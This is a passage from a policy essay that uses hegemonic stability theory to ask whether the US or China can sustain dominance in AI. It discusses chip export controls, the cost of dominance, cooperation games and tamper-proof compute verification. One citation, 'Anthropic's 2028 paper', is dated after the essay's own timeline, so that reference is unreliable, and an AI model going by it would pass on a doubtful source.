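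Washington has closed one of the workarounds that Anthropic complained about. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres abroad. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, would expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to this computing power entirely. This is the clearest sign so far that controls can widen the gap, though it is only one company's expectation.

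*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a congressional report from November on American companies that build on Chinese models with downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The companies chose these models because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough. The United States can lead at the frontier and still see its own companies choose Chinese models, which casts doubt on a plan to gain influence by exporting American AI.

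### The cost of staying ahead

Even a lead that survives Chinese competition may become too expensive. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt (2026), in a *Foreign Affairs* essay on AI empires, apply reasoning much like Gilpin's account of decline to both countries. They argue that empires fall less often to a challenger than to the cost of defending what they hold, and that the contest may therefore depend on who can finance it. (Schmidt, a former head of Google, is the same man whose deterrence plan Mazarr rejects.)

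Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt use the battleship *Dreadnought* of 1906 as their British example. It outclassed every other ship, including the rest of Britain's own fleet, so Germany could compete from nearly the same starting point. Britain almost doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, just as a Liberal government was introducing old-age pensions. After 1945, the debts from two world wars forced it to give up imperial assets. They conclude that a great power can manage only two of three things at once: technological leadership, global commitments and a generous welfare state. They note that American interest payments in 2024, at about $881 billion, already exceeded defence spending of about $874 billion. They think AI could drastically shorten the cycle of rise and overextension, which took earlier empires a century or more.

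The naval example is weaker than it looks. Britain still had more dreadnoughts than Germany in 1914, and the wars ruined its finances, not the shipbuilding. But in AI, as in naval power, a leader's own breakthrough can wipe out its accumulated advantage. The *Dreadnought* made Britain's older battleships obsolete, and a new training method that removed the need for today's enormous data centres would do the same to those American companies have built.

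The economist Andrew Watt objects to the treatment of debt. He argues that a government that borrows in its own currency can always pay, so American debt requires careful policy but is not a crushing burden. Real resources, such as chips and electricity, are the harder limits. The United States has the best chips but an ageing electricity grid, while China has plenty of power but a shortage of advanced chips. Watt thinks China has the advantage in energy.

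Private investors also pay for most American AI, whereas governments paid for battleships, and AI may earn back its cost. If it makes the whole economy more productive, Gilpin's assumption that the costs of dominance outgrow the means to pay for them could be wrong. But an attempt to secure primacy could also damage the economy on which primacy rests. Allison writes that data centres make up half of all American business investment, and he warns that if the expected productivity gains don't come, the crash could be worse than that of 2008 and disrupt defence plans.

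China faces the same strain, because it pays for its AI through state banks and debt. Gilpin's theory concerns relative decline, so the United States would lose its position only if its costs grew faster than China's. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees little sign of an arms control agreement and regards money and physical resources as the only constraints on the race. If he is right, each government has a reason to keep spending in the hope that the other will run out first, and both could end up too weak to be the stabiliser that Kindleberger wanted.

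## The objection that order does not depend on one dominant state

If neither the United States nor China can sustain dominance in AI, order will have to come from something other than a single dominant state. Several scholars in the 1980s thought this was possible, and they doubted that hegemons had kept order alone even in the past.

### When a few states share the cost

Hegemonic stability theory predicts disorder without a hegemon because it assumes that other states can't cooperate to provide public goods. In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) thought this assumption was probably false. He also noted that the theory applies only where order is a public good, so it covers fewer cases than its supporters supposed and may be wrong even in those.

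In the earlier example, five equal states each receive 60 from a good that costs 100, so none will pay for it alone. But two of them can split the cost, each paying 50 to receive 60, for a net gain of 10. Neither can free ride on the other, because a state left to pay the full cost would soon stop paying. The two states therefore provide the good, although the arrangement is unfair because the other three receive 60 each and pay nothing.

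Snidal used simple formal models to show that a hegemon's decline can even increase the world's total benefits and divide them better. If improving the good cost another 100 and yielded another 180, a hegemon that received half of all benefits would gain only 90. It would not pay for the improvement alone, and states used to its generosity might not offer to help. Among five equal states, each would gain 36, so three could split the cost at about 33 each, leaving the world 80 better off. But a hegemon could achieve the same result by persuading the others to contribute a total of just over 10, so the improvement comes from sharing the cost, not from the decline itself.

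The G7, a club of seven rich democracies, may be a real example of such a group. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* proposes that it has acted as the world economy's stabiliser. In AI the group could be even smaller. Colin Kahl estimates that American and Chinese companies together control about 80 per cent of the world's AI compute, so a deal between the two governments would cover most of it.

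### Agreements that hold without a hegemon

Robert Keohane, who named the theory, wanted to know why states ask for international rules as well as who supplies them. In *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982), he objected that the theory could not explain why rules often outlast the power behind them, or why they were more extensive in his own day than under British leadership in the late nineteenth century. He compared the rules to contracts between parties with long-term aims. States often bend or break them, and enforcement is not automatic, but they help each state know what to expect from the others.

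In his 1984 book *After Hegemony*, Keohane argued that states that expect to keep dealing with one another can go on cooperating after a hegemon declines. Monitoring makes this easier. Stone and colleagues cite the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization. It had no enforcement powers, but it made clear what each country had promised, so breaches were easier to recognise.

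Cooperation between the two paying states in the example depends on how quickly cheating is detected. Suppose both must pay every year, and one secretly stops, leaving its partner with the whole bill. The cheat saves 50 in the first year. Once the partner notices and stops paying too, each loses the 10 a year it gained from cooperating. After five years these losses cancel the cheat's saving, so a government that looks further ahead than that should keep paying. If the partner takes two years to notice, the cheat saves 100, and the losses take ten years to cancel it.

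An AI agreement would need a way to detect forbidden training runs. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could certify that a model's training had used less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the model. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase the secret keys it uses to sign these certificates.

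Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work out when two rivals would keep an agreement that relied on these devices. They give the agreement a value of 1 to each side, winning an AI race a value of *W*, and both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. If a race has a probability *d* of ending in catastrophe, and the first side to cheat otherwise wins with probability *p*, the agreement is stable when

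*W*(1 − *d*)*p* < 1

With *W* at 1.5 and *d* at 10 per cent, which they consider reasonable, neither side gains by cheating unless it has at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. Quick detection should keep that chance near 50 per cent, because the other side can respond at once. If winning is worth 2, the threshold drops to 56 per cent. Once *d* exceeds 1 − 1/*W*, which is one-third when *W* is 1.5, even certain victory in a race that escaped catastrophe would not justify starting it. (They print this limit as 1/*W*, but their own inequality gives 1 − 1/*W*.)

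Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the model makes agreements look somewhat too stable, because a government would presumably rather lose to a rival than see everyone killed. If defeat were worth half as much as the agreement, the 74 per cent threshold would fall to 61 per cent. The hardware is also unfinished, and inspections could miss tampering. If inspectors tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 doctored devices.

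The same inequality applies to a country deciding whether to sign. A country with an 80 per cent chance of winning would refuse unless it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 per cent or its rival offered concessions. Anthropic's 2028 paper predicts that talks with China will go best when the United States is far ahead. A wide lead might well make Beijing keener on an agreement, but it would also give Washington less reason to want one.

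### The historical record

In his 1987 study of monetary history, Eichengreen examined the cases that had inspired the theory. Britain officially adopted the gold standard in 1821 and stayed almost alone on it for half a century. Other countries followed in the 1870s, mainly because new silver discoveries threatened to cause inflation in countries whose currencies were backed by silver. Britain's success encouraged them, but nobody in London designed or imposed the system. Central banks did follow the Bank of England's interest rate, but they could do so because they already agreed that protecting their gold reserves came first and needed only a common signal. In the crises of 1873, 1890 and 1907, the Bank of England was more likely to borrow than to lend, while Paris was in a position to lend.

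The interwar years support the theory better. Central banks raised interest rates against one another to attract gold. This could not work for all of them, and it depressed the world economy. By the end of 1932, France and the United States held nearly 63 per cent of the world's monetary gold. Still, it is unclear how much a hegemon could have done. Britain borrowed $650 million from New York and Paris to defend the pound in 1931 but still had to leave the gold standard. Eichengreen thinks that larger loans might have saved the pound if the crisis was only a panic among investors, but would have only delayed its fall if the causes were deeper.

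After 1945, the United States was as dominant as the theory could require. It gave Europe $11.6 billion in Marshall Plan grants between 1948 and 1952. In the Bretton Woods negotiations, it limited its obligation to the new International Monetary Fund to $2.75 billion, whereas the British plan could have cost it $23 billion. Yet Britain, exhausted by the war and dependent on American money, won the right to devalue its currency if it was in serious difficulty and to keep capital controls. By the 1960s, the United States itself needed help. When speculators attacked the dollar's gold price in 1967 and 1968, a pool of countries sold $3 billion of gold to defend it, including $2.2 billion from the United States.

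Eichengreen concluded that monetary order had required collaboration even when one country dominated. If AI is similar, the United States would still have to bargain with its allies even with a lead, and they might win more than their size suggests.

In *Hegemonic stability theory*, Webb and Krasner tested the theory on the period since 1945. Krasner was among the scholars who had predicted that American decline would bring instability and less open markets. The American economy had lost much of its relative weight by 1970, but world trade continued to grow faster than production. In the 1970s trade grew by 6.0 per cent a year and production by 4.3 per cent, and between 1980 and 1987 the rates were 2.9 and 2.1 per cent. International bank credit rose from $12 billion in 1964 to $1,485 billion in 1985.

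Exchange rates became less stable, oil prices jumped twice, and growth slowed. Even so, Webb and Krasner judged that the world economy had performed too well for anyone to maintain both that stability requires a hegemon and that the United States was no longer one. They saw two possible replies for a defender of the theory. The United States might still have been a hegemon, though a weaker one, or the old rules might have lasted for a while after its power declined. Nobody had worked out how long such a delay should last, so these replies could reconcile the theory with almost any evidence. A lead of several months in AI raises the same problem, because a defender could call it hegemony if order held and too small to count if order failed.

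### Whether a hegemon would punish cheats

Eichengreen used a simple game to show why a hegemon might fail to make smaller states follow the rules. One country decides whether to break the monetary rules by devaluing its currency, which would increase its exports at a second country's expense. The second country then decides whether to devalue in return. Suppose that if only one country devalues, it gains 20 and the other loses 20, and that if both devalue, these effects cancel out. Each devaluation also causes disorder, and the two countries share the resulting loss of 30 in proportion to their size.

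| Result | Two equal countries | A country with a tenth of the system and one with nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| First country, if the other does not retaliate | +5 | +17 |
| First country, if the other retaliates | −30 | −6 |
| Other country, if it does not retaliate | −35 | −47 |
| Other country, if it retaliates | −30 | −54 |

Between equals, the injured country loses less by retaliating than by doing nothing, so the other expects punishment and keeps the rules. A small country can break the rules safely because a large one would recover 20 by retaliating but lose another 27 to disorder. The large country would do better to pay the small one between 17 and 47 to keep the rules, though other countries might then threaten to break them in order to get paid.

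Some real-world conditions favour the hegemon. A large country might punish one cheating country, even at a loss to itself, to deter others. Small countries that depend heavily on trade may suffer more from disorder than their size suggests. If the danger is human extinction, no country can expect to bear only a tenth of the harm.

The game also lets players retaliate only in kind. Suppose a small country attracted AI companies by letting them skip safety tests. Washington would gain little by abandoning its own tests, but it could stop selling the country chips and lose only the sales. In AI, America's power to punish other countries depends largely on controlling something they want and cannot easily get elsewhere.

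### Which benefits are public

Critics of the theory have also noted that China and Russia both spent years trying to join the World Trade Organization, whose members could deny them its benefits. If members can exclude free riders, no hegemon has to maintain the system for everyone.

Gowa thought the critics overstated their case. In her view, even the theory's questionable assumptions captured real obstacles to free trade, because each state's best policy depends on what others do and states don't have the same information. She thought the theory had a worse flaw, which was that it neglected the politics of trade between states with no government above them. Her defence also applies to AI, because a government that can withhold chips from a rival does not thereby know what the rival is training on the chips the rival already has.

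The benefits of AI governance differ widely in how public they are:

| Benefit | Can the supplier withhold it? | Does one country's use leave less for others? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of an AI catastrophe | No | No |
| Published safety research | Not after publication | No |
| Model weights released for download | Not after release | No |
| Paid access to a company's model | Yes | Only if computing power is short |
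| Advanced chips | Yes | Yes |

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, with contributors from Oxford's Martin School and the Carnegie Endowment, makes a similar distinction. Knowledge from safety research tends to spread, while the chips, money and skilled people that produce it are scarce and easy to withhold. The report also describes a "safety-capability paradox". Research on how a model reaches its answers can help people supervise it, but it can also help them build a stronger one. A government may therefore keep safety findings secret to avoid helping a rival.

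They suggest that great powers might behave like Olson's privileged group, making AI safer for their own sake and benefiting others too. Whether that is enough depends on how safety comes about. If it comes from a breakthrough, such as a reliable way to prove that a system will operate safely, one rich country could pay for it and publish the result. But if one careless developer can cause a catastrophe, the world is only as safe as its least careful country. American caution would not protect anyone from a reckless laboratory elsewhere unless the United States could also get that laboratory to comply.

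### Able but unwilling

Kindleberger blamed the Great Depression on a country that could have led and did not. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2017) called this the "Kindleberger trap" and warned that a rising China might repeat the American failure to provide global public goods. Chen (2017), in *China's Global Governance Challenge and Domestic Reforms*, thought instead that the United States was refusing a responsibility it was strong enough to take on, and that China was eager to do more but lacked the means.

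A country may also use its position to threaten others. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, political scientists who study economic coercion, argued in a 2025 essay that the United States was no longer the only country able to do so. Farrell explains in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* that Washington had tried to control AI development by restricting chips, but had to soften its threats because China dominated the supply of rare earths, metals that much of modern industry needs. Farrell and Newman also expected other countries to build alternatives to American technology after seeing how readily Washington used it against them, so each threat may make later ones less effective.

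The American record in AI since 2025 is mixed. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States, like Britain, declined to sign a declaration that China and dozens of other countries supported. It has since tightened some limits on Chinese access to chips and loosened others. It has also begun to supply some safety at home. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

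Other countries may benefit from the audits too, but the accord is voluntary and all six companies are American, so it falls far short of a hegemon setting rules for the world.

China has been more active than the United States in international forums. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) list its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, a 2024 plan to help other countries build AI capacity, and a 2025 governance action plan. They describe Washington as wary of such forums and China as presenting itself as a provider of public goods. Chinese companies also release many models for anyone to download. These models are closer to a public good than the ones American companies rent out, although criminals can download them too.

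Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge that China's diplomacy may be more show than substance. China's idea of safety also includes the safety of the regime. One benchmark from a government think tank tests how models handle "sensitive politics", including territorial claims. Other countries might welcome the training and cheap models without wanting rules written to protect China's regime. Wong and Fedasiuk want Washington to help shape international rules, mainly to protect American interests.

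Smaller countries supply some of the clearest public goods. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models and publishes much of what it finds. It warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. Regulators in Beijing can read that warning as easily as those in Washington. In 2025, Singapore brought together researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions to agree on priorities for safety research. These efforts cost far less than developing a frontier model. But the British institute can test an American model before release only if the model's maker grants access.

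### Who starts and who enforces

Defenders of the theory can reply that someone has to start the cooperation. In the example of five equal states, any two could pay for the good, but if each waits for the others, nobody pays. A leader can break the deadlock by offering to pay and pressing another state to join it. Institutions raise the same problem, because somebody has to pay for the monitoring that makes later cooperation easier. As Stone and colleagues note, Keohane himself thought that hegemons often supplied the institutions that later allowed other states to cooperate without a hegemon.

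Stone and colleagues modeled repeated cooperation to study how the leader's size affects it. A very large leader builds institutions with a few partners that contribute heavily, while a smaller leader attracts more countries but asks less of each. In AI, a very large leader might produce strict rules that leave out a dangerous developer, and a smaller one might include everyone under rules too weak to help. However, the model can't show whether cooperation needs a leader, because in it the largest state always chooses the partners and sets the terms.

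Hardware verification might also need American power to get started. Petrie and colleagues expected US export controls to be one of the main forces behind its development. When they wrote in April 2025, a Biden administration rule was due to require stronger security in some foreign data centres, but the Trump administration abandoned it the following month. The other force they identified, companies' wish to protect their models from theft, does not depend on the US government.

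Starting an agreement may take much less power than the theory supposes. Singapore could host the talks, and Britain could help test the models. Enforcement is harder, because neither could punish the United States or China for cheating. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could police each other if each designed and built the tamper-proof cases for the other's chips. Each would then have a strong incentive to make cases that the other could not open. Neither bloc would have to trust the other or accept its leadership, but both would have to agree to the exchange.
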